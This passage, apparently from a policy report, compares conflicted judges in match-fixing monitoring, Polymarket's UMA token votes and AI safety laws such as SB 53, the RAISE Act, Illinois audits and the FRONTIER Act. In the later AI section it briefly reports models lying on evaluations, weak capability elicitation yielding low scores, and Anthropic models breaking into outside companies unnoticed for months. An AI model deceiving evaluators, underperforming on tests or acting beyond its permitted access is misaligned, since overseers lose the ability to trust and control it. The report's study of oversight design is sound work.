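| Cricket | 6 | 59 |

IBIA and Sportradar report similar totals for tennis, but Sportradar's football total is more than five times IBIA's. Khalid Ali, IBIA's chief executive, said in an interview that 99.96% of about 950,000 football matches from 2017 to 2023 raised no concern. That means about one in 2,500 did raise concern, whereas Sportradar's rate for football in 2025 was one in 326. A recent surge in fixing probably doesn't explain the difference, since Sportradar's football count fell from 881 in 2023 to 618 in 2025. The two organisations probably cover different matches and require different amounts of evidence. Neither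 figure shows how many fixed matches both organisations missed.

The British total includes betting that was merely unusual, and several companies may report the same match. The total rose 17% from 501 the year before. The Gambling Commission treats it as an indicator of both risk and vigilance, so the rise could mean more fixing, more careful bookmakers or both. There were 132 and 138 reports in the next two quarters.

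IBIA's total number of alerts also rose by 29% in 2025, from 232 to 300. IBIA attributed the increase to wider monitoring and better analysis (*Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity*, 2026). It reported 70 alerts in the first quarter of 2026 (*Integrity Report*, 2026), 76 in the second (*Q2 Integrity Report 2026*, 2026) and 67 in the third. The nine-month total of 213 was slightly below the previous year's pace.

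In cases announced in 2025, authorities used the association's data to prove corruption in 54 matches and sanctioned 24 players, officials and teams. Investigations can take years, so many of those matches may have produced alerts before 2025, and most of the 300 alerts may still be unresolved. Dividing 54 by 300, which gives 18%, therefore doesn't show what share of alerts were correct.

Tennis accounted for 16 of the 24 sanctions, including six against umpires, while football accounted for only three despite having more alerts. One possible reason is that tennis has a specialised agency to follow up alerts.

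### Why most first warnings can be wrong

A monitor can be accurate and still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm, because honest matches vastly outnumber fixed ones. Suppose fixers corrupt one match in 1,000. A monitor catches 90% of fixed matches and wrongly flags only 0.5% of honest ones. Out of a million matches, it flags 900 of the 1,000 fixed ones and 4,995 of the 999,000 honest ones. The share of flags that are right is

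900 ÷ (900 + 4,995) ≈ 15%.

The result depends heavily on how common fixing is.

| Fixed matches | Correct flags per million matches | False flags per million matches | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | about 5,000 | 2% |

A second check makes the results much more accurate. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the correctly flagged matches and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. That leaves 810 fixed matches and about 250 honest ones, so 76% of the confirmed cases are right. The total, about 1,060 per million matches, is close to the number that Sportradar reports, though this doesn't mean that its error rates match the example. The second check also rejects 90 fixed matches that were correctly flagged, which brings the number missed to 190 out of 1,000.

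This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. A reviewer who looks only at the same odds as the monitor will tend to make the same mistakes, so account records, interviews and replies from other bookmakers add more than a second look at the original data.

The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA) lists innocent causes of alerts, such as badly set odds, well-informed customers, tired players and playing conditions. In its update on the last quarter of 2025, the ITIA (2026) says "an alert on its own is not evidence of match fixing". That is slightly too strong, since the flag in the example raises the chance of a fix from 0.1% to 15%. But a sport that banned every flagged player would still mostly punish innocent people.

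### How tennis separates investigators from judges

Tennis's governing bodies replaced the Tennis Integrity Unit with the ITIA in 2021. An independent panel had criticised how little action followed suspicious betting on tennis, according to Open Court, a tennis news site. In response, the governing bodies promised to carry out its recommendations and pointed out that the panel had found no evidence of a cover-up.

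In the ITIA's *Annual Review 2025*, the agency's chair, Jennie Price, says part of its purpose is to protect "our funders' events". A scandal at a major tournament would embarrass the tennis organisations that pay the investigators. Even so, the investigators identified several linked groups in tennis that had worked with wider criminal networks, and police have made arrests.

The agency received 23 alerts in the last quarter of 2025, all from events below the top level of professional tennis. It warns against concluding that lower-level tennis is more corrupt, because there are far more matches at that level. Its investigators also rely on tips. In September 2025 it launched a WhatsApp service where players and officials can ask questions or report concerns, anonymously if they prefer. About 14% of the 54 messages in the service's first months concerned corrupt approaches. If a player refuses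 a bribe and no bet follows, bookmakers have nothing to detect, so the player's report may be the only evidence.

Hearing officers from outside the agency decide the contested cases it brings. *Tennis Integrity Supervisory Board strengthens independent hearing officer panel* describes one of them, Amani Khalifa, as an arbitration lawyer and former professional player. In October 2025, Khalifa heard the case against the French player Quentin Folliot and found 27 breaches of the anti-corruption rules. Folliot received a 20-year ban and a $70,000 fine and has to repay more than $44,000, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *Tennis Anti-Corruption*. The same investigation had already led to sanctions against five other players.

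Players can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, and some succeed. In 2023, Khalifa, who was independent of the investigators, gave another French player, Sherazad Reix, a four-year ban and a $30,000 fine for six breaches. The court upheld only three of the breaches, halved the ban and cut the fine to $10,000, as *Court of Arbitration for Sport partially upholds Sherazad Reix appeal* reports.

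The separation is incomplete. The supervisory board that appoints the hearing officers also oversees the agency, so an officer who often ruled against the agency might worry about reappointment. The agency can also avoid a hearing by agreeing a punishment directly with the accused person. According to the ITIA's *Summary of changes to TACP and TADP 2025*, it may do this once it believes it has a realistic prospect of proving the case. The person gives up the right to a hearing and an appeal. Under the ITIA's *Tennis Anti-Corruption Program 2026* (2026), the agreement is final, although the agency can later reduce the punishment if the person provides substantial help.

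These agreements save time and money when the accused is guilty and admits it. But suppose an innocent player thinks going to a hearing carries a 30% chance of a four-year ban. The expected ban is 1.2 years, so an offer of one year may look attractive, especially to someone who can't afford a lawyer. The agency's pilot scheme for supporting players offers free legal help in doping cases but only counselling in corruption cases.

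### When a league investigates itself

The big American leagues also receive alerts from outside monitors but investigate and judge the cases themselves. In *Wave of sports-betting scandals proves the need for an independent watchdog*, Pokorny and Hass (2026) argue that this makes the leagues' decisions hard to trust, even if the leagues do their best. Both authors used to work in a federal prosecutor's office. They note that the leagues reportedly earn more than $1 billion a year from gambling partnerships.

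Pokorny and Hass's main example is the NBA's investigation into unusual bets on the basketball player Terry Rozier. The league hired outside lawyers, examined evidence including Rozier's phone and found no violation of its rules. Federal prosecutors later charged Rozier as part of a wider gambling conspiracy. In baseball, prosecutors accuse the pitcher Emmanuel Clase of taking part in a scheme that had run for more than two years before the first alert, which concerned bets on a teammate. Both cases were only accusations when Pokorny and Hass wrote about them in March 2026.

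These cases are weaker evidence against self-policing than they first appear. Prosecutors can force witnesses and banks to hand over evidence, while a league mostly depends on people under contract to provide it. The NBA might have missed something because it lacked those powers rather than because it wanted to clear its player. In the baseball case, the late alert was a detection failure that happened before the league had anything to judge.

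Pokorny and Hass propose an independent commissioner, paid for by the leagues, whose authority would come from contracts. This would make a decision to clear a player more credible, because the commissioner wouldn't be responsible for the league's income. But the commissioner would have no more power than a league to obtain an outsider's bank records. The ITIA has the same limitation, which is one reason it works with the police.

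### Why bookmakers report, and when they might not

The system relies on bookmakers to report suspicious bets that they could keep quiet about. Most have a good reason to report them because, unlike an AI developer that understates a danger, a bookmaker usually loses money on a rigged result.

Suppose the favourite in a minor match has an 80% chance of winning, and a bookmaker pays £5 for every £1 bet on the underdog, including the stake. Fixers bet £5,000 on the underdog and bribe the favourite to lose. The bookmaker pays them a profit of £20,000. If other customers staked £2,000 on the favourite, the bookmaker keeps that money and loses £18,000 overall. An early warning from a competitor could have prevented most of this loss.

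In a popular match, honest customers might stake £40,000 on the favourite instead of £2,000. The bookmaker still pays the fixers £20,000 but keeps the other customers' £40,000, so the fix leaves it £20,000 better off. It may still report the bets to keep its customers' trust and its licence, but it has an immediate financial reason not to. Bookmakers therefore have the strongest incentive to report fixes in small markets, where the fixers supply most of the money.

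Legal duties partly fill this gap. Malta, like Britain, requires licensed companies to report suspicious bets. The Malta Gaming Authority reminded them of this before the 2026 football World Cup in *MGA Calls for Heightened Vigilance and Suspicious Betting Reporting*. But a duty to report suspicious bets doesn't make companies look for them. When the Maltese regulator examined companies that had filed few or no reports, it found that several began an internal investigation only after an outside monitor sent an alert, according to Walsh. Waiting saves a company money, but if every company waited for someone else's alert, nobody would raise the first one.

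The regulator's overall verdict was more favourable. Many of the companies had low betting limits and offered few risky markets, so they probably did receive fewer suspicious bets. An outsider who saw only the number of reports couldn't have told these companies apart from the ones that weren't looking for suspicious bets.

A company could also profit from an alert by betting with a competitor on the expected result. IBIA's code forbids both companies and their employees from doing this.

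It is harder to stop a bookmaker from using suspicion as an excuse not to pay. Under the code, members should consider freezing the winnings from suspicious bets, which deters fixers and keeps the money within reach of investigators. But if an honest customer who has studied a minor league closely wins £20,000, the bookmaker can keep that money, at least temporarily, by treating the bet as suspicious. The bookmaker is then a conflicted resolver, because it decides whether the bet looks corrupt and benefits from deciding that it does.

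The customer may find it difficult to object, because members must keep alerts confidential and may not warn people that they are under investigation. This prevents fixers from destroying evidence, but it also means an honest customer can't see the case against them. The association's officer provides some protection by asking whether other bookmakers saw the same pattern, but the officer works for an organisation that bookmakers run, and the code doesn't require a member to wait for the officer's conclusion before freezing a payment. The sport's investigation can also be slow. Folliot's hearing took place 17 months after his provisional suspension began.

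Cancelling only the suspicious bets can increase a bookmaker's profit from a fix. The Gambling Commission can void an individual bet without affecting other bets on the same event, and the bookmaker then returns the stake on the voided bet. In the popular match, the bookmaker would return the fixers' £5,000 and keep the £40,000 that honest customers lost on a player who was trying to lose. Its gain would rise from £20,000 to £40,000.

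Some bookmakers were more generous after a suspicious fight in the UFC, a mixed martial arts competition. Several prominent companies returned customers' stakes although nobody had officially confirmed a fix. A rule requiring refunds on every bet would remove the bookmaker's gain in the popular match. It would also give everyone who backed the loser a reason to allege a fix, so somebody other than the bookmaker and its customers would have to decide when the rule applied.

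## What happens when the people who settle a bet also hold a position in it?

A bookmaker that freezes a suspicious bet has a stake in its own decision. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, customers can have the same conflict of interest. They trade shares in the answers to questions such as whether two countries will agree a ceasefire by a certain date. Each share pays $1 if its answer wins and nothing if it loses, so someone who buys a "Yes" share for 30 cents makes 70 cents if Yes wins.

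When traders disagree about the outcome of a bet, Polymarket leaves the decision to UMA, an outside service that holds a vote among the owners of a digital token of the same name. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), reports that most of these voters are anonymous and that people with more tokens have more votes. Nothing prevents them from voting on a bet in which they have money.

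### From a proposal to a vote

Most markets never reach a vote. Polymarket describes the process as follows:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Others have two hours to challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. A first challenge starts a new round with a second proposal.
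4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders. They can debate it for 24 to 48 hours and then vote over about 48 hours.

A proposer who is wrong, or who proposes an answer too early, loses the bond. Polymarket skips this process for bets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall. Software compares two average prices from a data feed, so nobody has to judge the outcome.

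Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to restrict who can propose an answer to an approved list, which had 177 addresses that November. Its documentation says that anyone can propose one, but this is no longer true of every market. Incorrect proposals fell by 59% in the first month and disputes by 68%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). This is a before-and-after comparison by an interested party, but it makes sense that people with a good record make fewer mistakes. Under UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, membership is based on past proposals, and Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, makes the final decision.

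People must deposit, or "stake", their tokens before they can vote. They submit their votes in secret and reveal them later. Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, an answer wins only if holders of 65% of all staked tokens agree on it. Otherwise the question moves to another round. When this version launched in 2023, voters lost 0.1% of their stake for each vote they missed or got wrong, and those tokens went to those who had voted correctly.

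A vote is "wrong" here if it differs from the winning answer. UMA relies on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If voters expect one another to be truthful, they avoid the penalty by telling the truth. But if they expect a large holder to swing the vote to a false answer, they avoid it by supporting that answer, and the minority who vote honestly are penalized.

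### What a false vote costs

Suppose a voter has staked tokens worth $5 million. "Yes" shares in a disputed market cost 10 cents because almost everyone thinks the answer is no. The voter buys 500,000 of them for $50,000 and then votes Yes. If Yes wins, the shares pay $500,000, a profit of $450,000. If No wins, the voter loses the $50,000 and pays a $5,000 penalty.

Without the penalty, the plan would make money on average if it had more than a 10% chance of success. The penalty raises that threshold to only 10.9%. An ordinary trader faces nearly the same odds but can't influence the answer.

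UMA's better defence is the price of the token. If traders stopped trusting the votes, the token might lose value, and the largest holders would lose the most. A 10% fall would cost this voter $500,000, more than the profit on the shares. But a voter with only $50,000 in tokens would lose $5,000, and might still profit by joining a larger group. The defence also works only if the false vote lowers the price, which requires other people to notice the vote and care.

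### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, and about $7 million had changed hands. The two countries had reached no qualifying agreement, so it was too early to settle the bet. Somebody proposed settling it as Yes anyway. Others challenged the proposal, as the system is designed to allow, but the vote upheld it.

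A holder of many UMA tokens voted Yes and swayed the result, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket acknowledged that its users had not expected the outcome but didn't refund them.

Ukraine and the United States signed a minerals deal on April 30, a month after the deadline. The people who had bet on No were right, but they lost their money.

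Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, use this case to argue that public evidence is not enough to protect a market. Anyone could check that there was no deal. The bonds gave challengers a reason to do their job, and they did it. But UMA's vote was the last step, and no independent body could correct it.

### When the question has no clear answer

The minerals market had a correct answer, but a vote is harder to judge when the question is unclear, as in a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. In late June, he wore an outfit that a menswear expert told Wired met the technical definition of a suit. Traders proposed settling the market as Yes, others challenged this, and the question went to three votes. Each time, between 92% and 94% of the voting power went against counting the outfit as a suit, according to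 Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market settled as No on July 8.

Critics suspected that large holders of UMA tokens had voted to protect their own bets. The market's trading volume was $242 million, while all UMA tokens were worth about $95 million, and the ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens used in an average vote. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports these figures but says there was no proof of manipulation.

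Comparing $242 million with $95 million makes the problem look worse than it is, because volume counts every trade. A share that ten people buy and sell in turn counts ten times but pays out only once. The voters also had an honest reason to choose No. The Defiant reported that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, so voting No was at least consistent.

The 93% majority isn't conclusive either, because it could have come from honest agreement, imitation or manipulation. Voters who privately thought it was a suit had a reason to vote No once they expected No to win.

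UMA's design assumes that voters will usually converge on the correct or fair answer. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) criticizes this assumption, and the criticism also applies to Kleros, which also uses token votes. If the facts and rules don't point to one answer, voters might rely on what seems fair, but people in a dispute often disagree about what is fair.

Such disputes have become larger. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a market got stuck in June 2026 because an interim agreement with Iran might not count as "permanent" peace. In another case, the company Strategy sold bitcoin before a market's deadline but disclosed the sale after it. The voters chose No in that dispute, which The Defiant put at $85 million.

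One trader who claimed to have lost $500,000 on the Strategy market blamed Polymarket rather than the voters. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, the trader argued that Polymarket had changed the rules and that UMA's voters were then "forced to ratify" the result. Losing money gave the trader a motive to complain, but Polymarket and the voters do both have power over the result. Polymarket writes the question and can add "additional context" after trading begins, which voters should take into account. It isn't allowed to change the question's basic intent, but the dispute can be about what that intent was.

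*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,549 of these clarifications across 185,550 questions. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer. That is better than changing the rules during a dispute, but many traders will already have bought shares by then.

### How often do voters have a stake?

The Wall Street Journal compared UMA's voting records with Polymarket accounts and directly linked at least 60% of the past year's active voters to those accounts, according to Benzinga's *Polymarket's Rough Weekend* (2026). In nearly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets (accounts that hold tokens) had more than half of the voting power.

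The one-in-five figure matters more than the 60%, because having a Polymarket account isn't a conflict of interest in itself. It could be too low, because a voter can bet from an account that nobody has linked to their tokens. It also doesn't measure how often voters with a bet changed the result, since a dispute would count even if the only such voter had bet $50 and held a tiny share of the tokens.

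An answer needs the support of 65% of the staked tokens, so ten wallets with half of them couldn't force an answer by themselves, but they could block one.

Polymarket told the Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. Nechepurenko's data contain 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. The figures are compatible because a first challenge restarts the process without a vote. Many votes also concern timing rather than substance. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 past votes and found that 54% ended in a decision that the proposal had come too early.

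The low dispute rate is good evidence that most questions have obvious answers. It is weaker evidence of how good the votes are, because voters only see cases that traders have already contested twice. The number of disputes is also rising. Chepkova (2026) reported in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that Polymarket had seen more than 1,150 disputes in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025.

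### How much should voters be able to lose?

Liu and colleagues propose a system in which a false vote would never be profitable. In each market, the people who can force a false result must stand to lose at least as much as they could gain from it.

If it takes 65% of the committed stake to win a vote, and a false result is worth G to the attackers, then the total stake W that voters commit to the market must satisfy

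0.65 × W ≥ G, or W ≥ G ÷ 0.65.

If a false result would be worth $65,000, the market needs $100,000 of committed stake. The attackers lose everything they stake on the false answer, so their profit depends on how much stake the market has.

| Stake committed | Stake needed to win the vote | Profit from a false result worth $65,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $52,000 | $13,000 |
| $100,000 | $65,000 | $0 |
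| $150,000 | $97,500 | −$32,500 |

Under a penalty of 0.1%, by contrast, attackers who staked $65,000 would risk only $65. They would need to stake $65 million to risk as much as they could gain, and even then they would pay only if they lost the vote.

Voters can weaken this protection by using the same stake twice. Suppose they commit the same $100,000 to two markets, and an attacker would gain $65,000 by falsifying the result of either one. A group with $65,000 of that stake could falsify both results, gain $130,000 and lose only $65,000. Liu and colleagues therefore also limit how much each voter's stake can support across all open votes, so the two markets together would need $200,000 in stake.

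They tested the condition on 3,029 Polymarket markets that traders had challenged. In 24 of them (under 1%), the required stake was more than all UMA voters had available. These were the markets with the most money at issue relative to the available stake. The calculation is deliberately cautious because it assumes that attackers could win the full value of all open positions, when in practice they would probably hold only some of the winning shares.

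Someone has to decide who deserves a large penalty. If the vote decided this, attackers who won it would never pay, so Liu and colleagues add a second tier of review. The market pays out after the vote, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a time, 48 hours in their simulations. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the people who voted for the false answer lose their stake, which is used to compensate the traders they harmed.

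The reviewer doesn't reverse the payout. Traders therefore get their money quickly, and the reviewer handles only appealed cases. In the minerals market, people with Yes shares would still have received their winnings, but the voters who supported Yes would have paid for the losses of people with No shares.

The mathematical guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that somebody appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer always decides correctly. If either assumption failed half the time, the attackers in the example would expect to lose only $32,500, and the market would need $200,000 of stake instead of $100,000. The design also doesn't specify who the reviewer should be or who pays for the work. If the reviewer held shares in the market, the bet would again be settled by someone with a position in it.

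The condition doesn't help with the suit market either. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions because voters don't deserve a penalty for missing the correct answer when there isn't one. They recommend wording questions more clearly, naming sources and setting rules for unusual cases before a dispute begins.

### Do the experts always have a stake?

UMA.rocks, a group involved in UMA voting, removed a prominent member known as "Scout" over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding positions in them, and defended the practice by arguing that the only alternative to traders with a conflict of interest is "morons with no conflict of interest".

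This has some merit. One bet in the Journal's investigation was on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders disagreed over whether that counted. To answer well, a voter has to read the contract closely and know how the parties relate to each other. People who have followed the subject for months are good at this, and many of them follow it because they bet on it. A voter with no position has little reason to spend an evening on the question when a wrong answer costs 0.1% of their stake.

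But UMA also settled the disputes, about four out of five, in which the Journal found no voter with a stake. Unless most of those involved hidden bets, voters without a position can evidently settle disputes, though we don't know how well.

Paying disinterested people to do the work may also be cheap. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, rewards of about $120 per market would attract enough voters to settle 99% of the markets that had enough stake, if checking the answer took an average voter about five minutes, or about $480 if it took 20 minutes. One forfeited $750 bond would cover either amount. The cost is low partly because one or two large voters are often enough, so paying them would not reduce the concentration of votes.

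Twenty minutes is too short for a hard case, but even expert review is affordable at this scale. Three specialists each spending five hours on a dispute at $200 an hour would cost $3,000. If the 46% of the 1,150 disputes that weren't only about timing needed this review, the total would be about $1.6 million. It would be harder to find specialists on every subject within a few days and to check that none had placed a bet.

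AI evaluation has a similar shortage, since many of the people who know how to draw out a model's abilities work for companies that sell models.

### When the exchange settles its own contracts

Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, decides disputes itself. It is registered as an exchange with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets. Polymarket's use of UMA, which began in 2022, supported its argument that it was a decentralised offshore system outside the CFTC's authority, according to Chepkova. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, told the Journal that Polymarket should be responsible for settling disputes. Polymarket disclaims that responsibility in its terms of use.

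An exchange that settles its own contracts usually has a weaker conflict of interest than an AI developer that judges its own model, because the developer has a preferred answer. The exchange's customers bet against each other, and it earns fees from both sides, so it usually has no direct reason to prefer Yes to No. It may still want to please its biggest customers or avoid admitting that it wrote a bad question, and it would have a direct stake if it traded in its own markets.

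Customers can at least identify who made the decision and complain to a regulator. Roberts (2025), a journalist at Fortune, thought Kalshi's more legalistic approach to disputes and ethics gave it an advantage over Polymarket. Liu and colleagues also credit a trusted operator with being able to correct mistakes and manipulation. But the operator's staff have to handle every market, and the arrangement works only if the operator deserves that trust.

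A vague question is still vague when a central authority settles the bet. In February 2026, Kalshi treated the rapper Cardi B's appearance at the Super Bowl as ambiguous, while Polymarket paid out on a disputed bet about it, according to a headline on Fortune's *Polymarket* page.

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures, requires registered exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. Exchanges must also minimise conflicts of interest in their decisions and have a process for resolving them. These rules leave each exchange a lot of freedom in how it settles a disputed contract.

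As adopted in 1999, a more specific CFTC rule, 17 CFR 1.69, requires members of an exchange's board and certain committees to abstain from a significant decision if they know they have a direct and substantial financial interest in the result, including through their own trading positions. The CFTC wrote the rule mainly for emergency measures and some changes to the deposits that traders must provide, so it may not cover an ordinary ruling on whether a truce counts as a ceasefire.

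The same rule allows a board or committee to let a conflicted member join the discussion, but not the vote, if this is consistent with the public interest. The board or committee must consider whether the member has special expertise when making this decision. Under such a rule, Scout could explain the contract to the other voters and point out evidence they had missed, and they would then decide without Scout.

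UMA already has a debate period in which traders could do this. But its voters don't sit on an exchange's committee, and an abstention rule would be hard to enforce while they are anonymous, because a voter could declare no interest and bet from another account.

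## Which outside checks do AI laws and company practice already provide?

UMA's voters can hide their identities by opening new accounts, but the companies that build the most capable AI models are few and well known, so legislators can regulate them directly. Most of the laws passed so far require a developer to describe its own testing. Illinois will also require an outside audit in 2028, and a bill in the US Congress would add licensed assessors with access to the developer's internal records.

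### Disclosure in California and New York

California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before offering a new model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

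The developer must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model. It complies if it truthfully answers that none did.

SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks from retaliation when they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise it internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

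New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. It cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The larger fine equals about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers will pay for the office through a levy, so no developer can negotiate its own fee.

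California and New York both rely heavily on the developer's good faith. The legislative findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and by the New York State Senate, state that safety will "depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### The European Union's code of practice

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws because all three mainly require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Under the EU law, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but must then show compliance another way.

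The code goes further than the two US states on outside testing. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they have looked for evaluators and found none. The developer itself decides whether either exception applies. The European Commission can also evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it.

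Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That is more than the $1.4 billion penalty needed to deter the false report in the earlier example, where outsiders had a one in five chance of detecting it.

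### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois enacted its AI safety law on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require an annual independent audit. The audits begin in 2028 and cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer has to give the auditor the materials it reasonably needs, but can make the auditor read them on site and can restrict note-taking. It then publishes a redacted report within 30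 days and sends the state the same version.

The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that this tests companies against their own standards. For example, an auditor applying xAI's old 50% limit on lying would have had to accept Grok 4.1 Thinking's score of 49%.

Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies without any reported injuries, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report the break-ins. The 72 hours also start only when the developer learns what happened, and Anthropic didn't know about the break-ins for months.

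### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), its provisions come from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The House sent it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. The bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends.

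The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as the states, then adds duties as companies grow.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a framework; undergo an annual compliance audit; register |
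| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor |

The annual audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, but the federal government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could no longer pass just by following weak rules of its own. The bill is inconsistent about whether officials would see the full audit report. One clause gives them the redacted version, while another requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication.

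The licensed assessor, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, including for models used only inside the company. To get a licence, an applicant would submit its proposed tests and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and show that it is independent of the AI industry.

Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year, and the only catastrophe it could cause would do $1 trillion of damage. Its precautions are adequate if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is below 2%. An IVO that estimates the chance at 1% would approve them, and one that estimates 3% would reject them. Both estimates could be honest, because there is so little evidence about rare disasters. Many people would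 consider even a 1% yearly chance of such a disaster far too high, whatever the benefits.

### Hiring an IVO, and losing one's licence

The developer would choose its own IVO. The bill bars the annual auditor from holding a stake in the developer or accepting payment that depends on the result, but it doesn't repeat those bans for IVOs. Instead, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding.

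An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. A Nevada test laboratory, by contrast, gives its results to the client, which passes them on. The AI developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the plan is good enough. The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much as the Gujarat researchers had pollution readings repeated, though the bill sets no minimum number of these assessments.

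The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if:

- its plan proves materially misleading, or it departs from the plan in a way that seriously weakens its work
- it loses its independence from the industry
- technology makes its methods obsolete
- it fails to meet its legal duties
- a model it verified turns out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored by the developer.

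The last rule rewards an IVO for reporting problems. But the Under Secretary can apply it only after somebody discovers the mistake, whereas a developer can react to a critical report immediately. The bill doesn't stop the developer from hiring a more lenient IVO next time, although the regulations could.

An IVO would also have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity, few firms might accept work that could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But the immunity leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work, and the bill sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misrepresents its findings.

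Developers that break the main reporting and assessment rules would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill prohibits knowingly inaccurate statements in reports on new models, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that made little effort to elicit a model's capabilities and accurately reported the low scores might therefore not have broken the rule on false statements.

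An independent verification organization (IVO) that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison.

### Who would do what

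The table divides the seven functions behind a safety verdict under each set of rules. The last column describes very large developers.

| Function | California and New York | EU, for companies that sign the code | Illinois, from 2028 | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Developer | Developer, guided by the code | Developer | Developer, within federal minimums; IVO for its own assessment |
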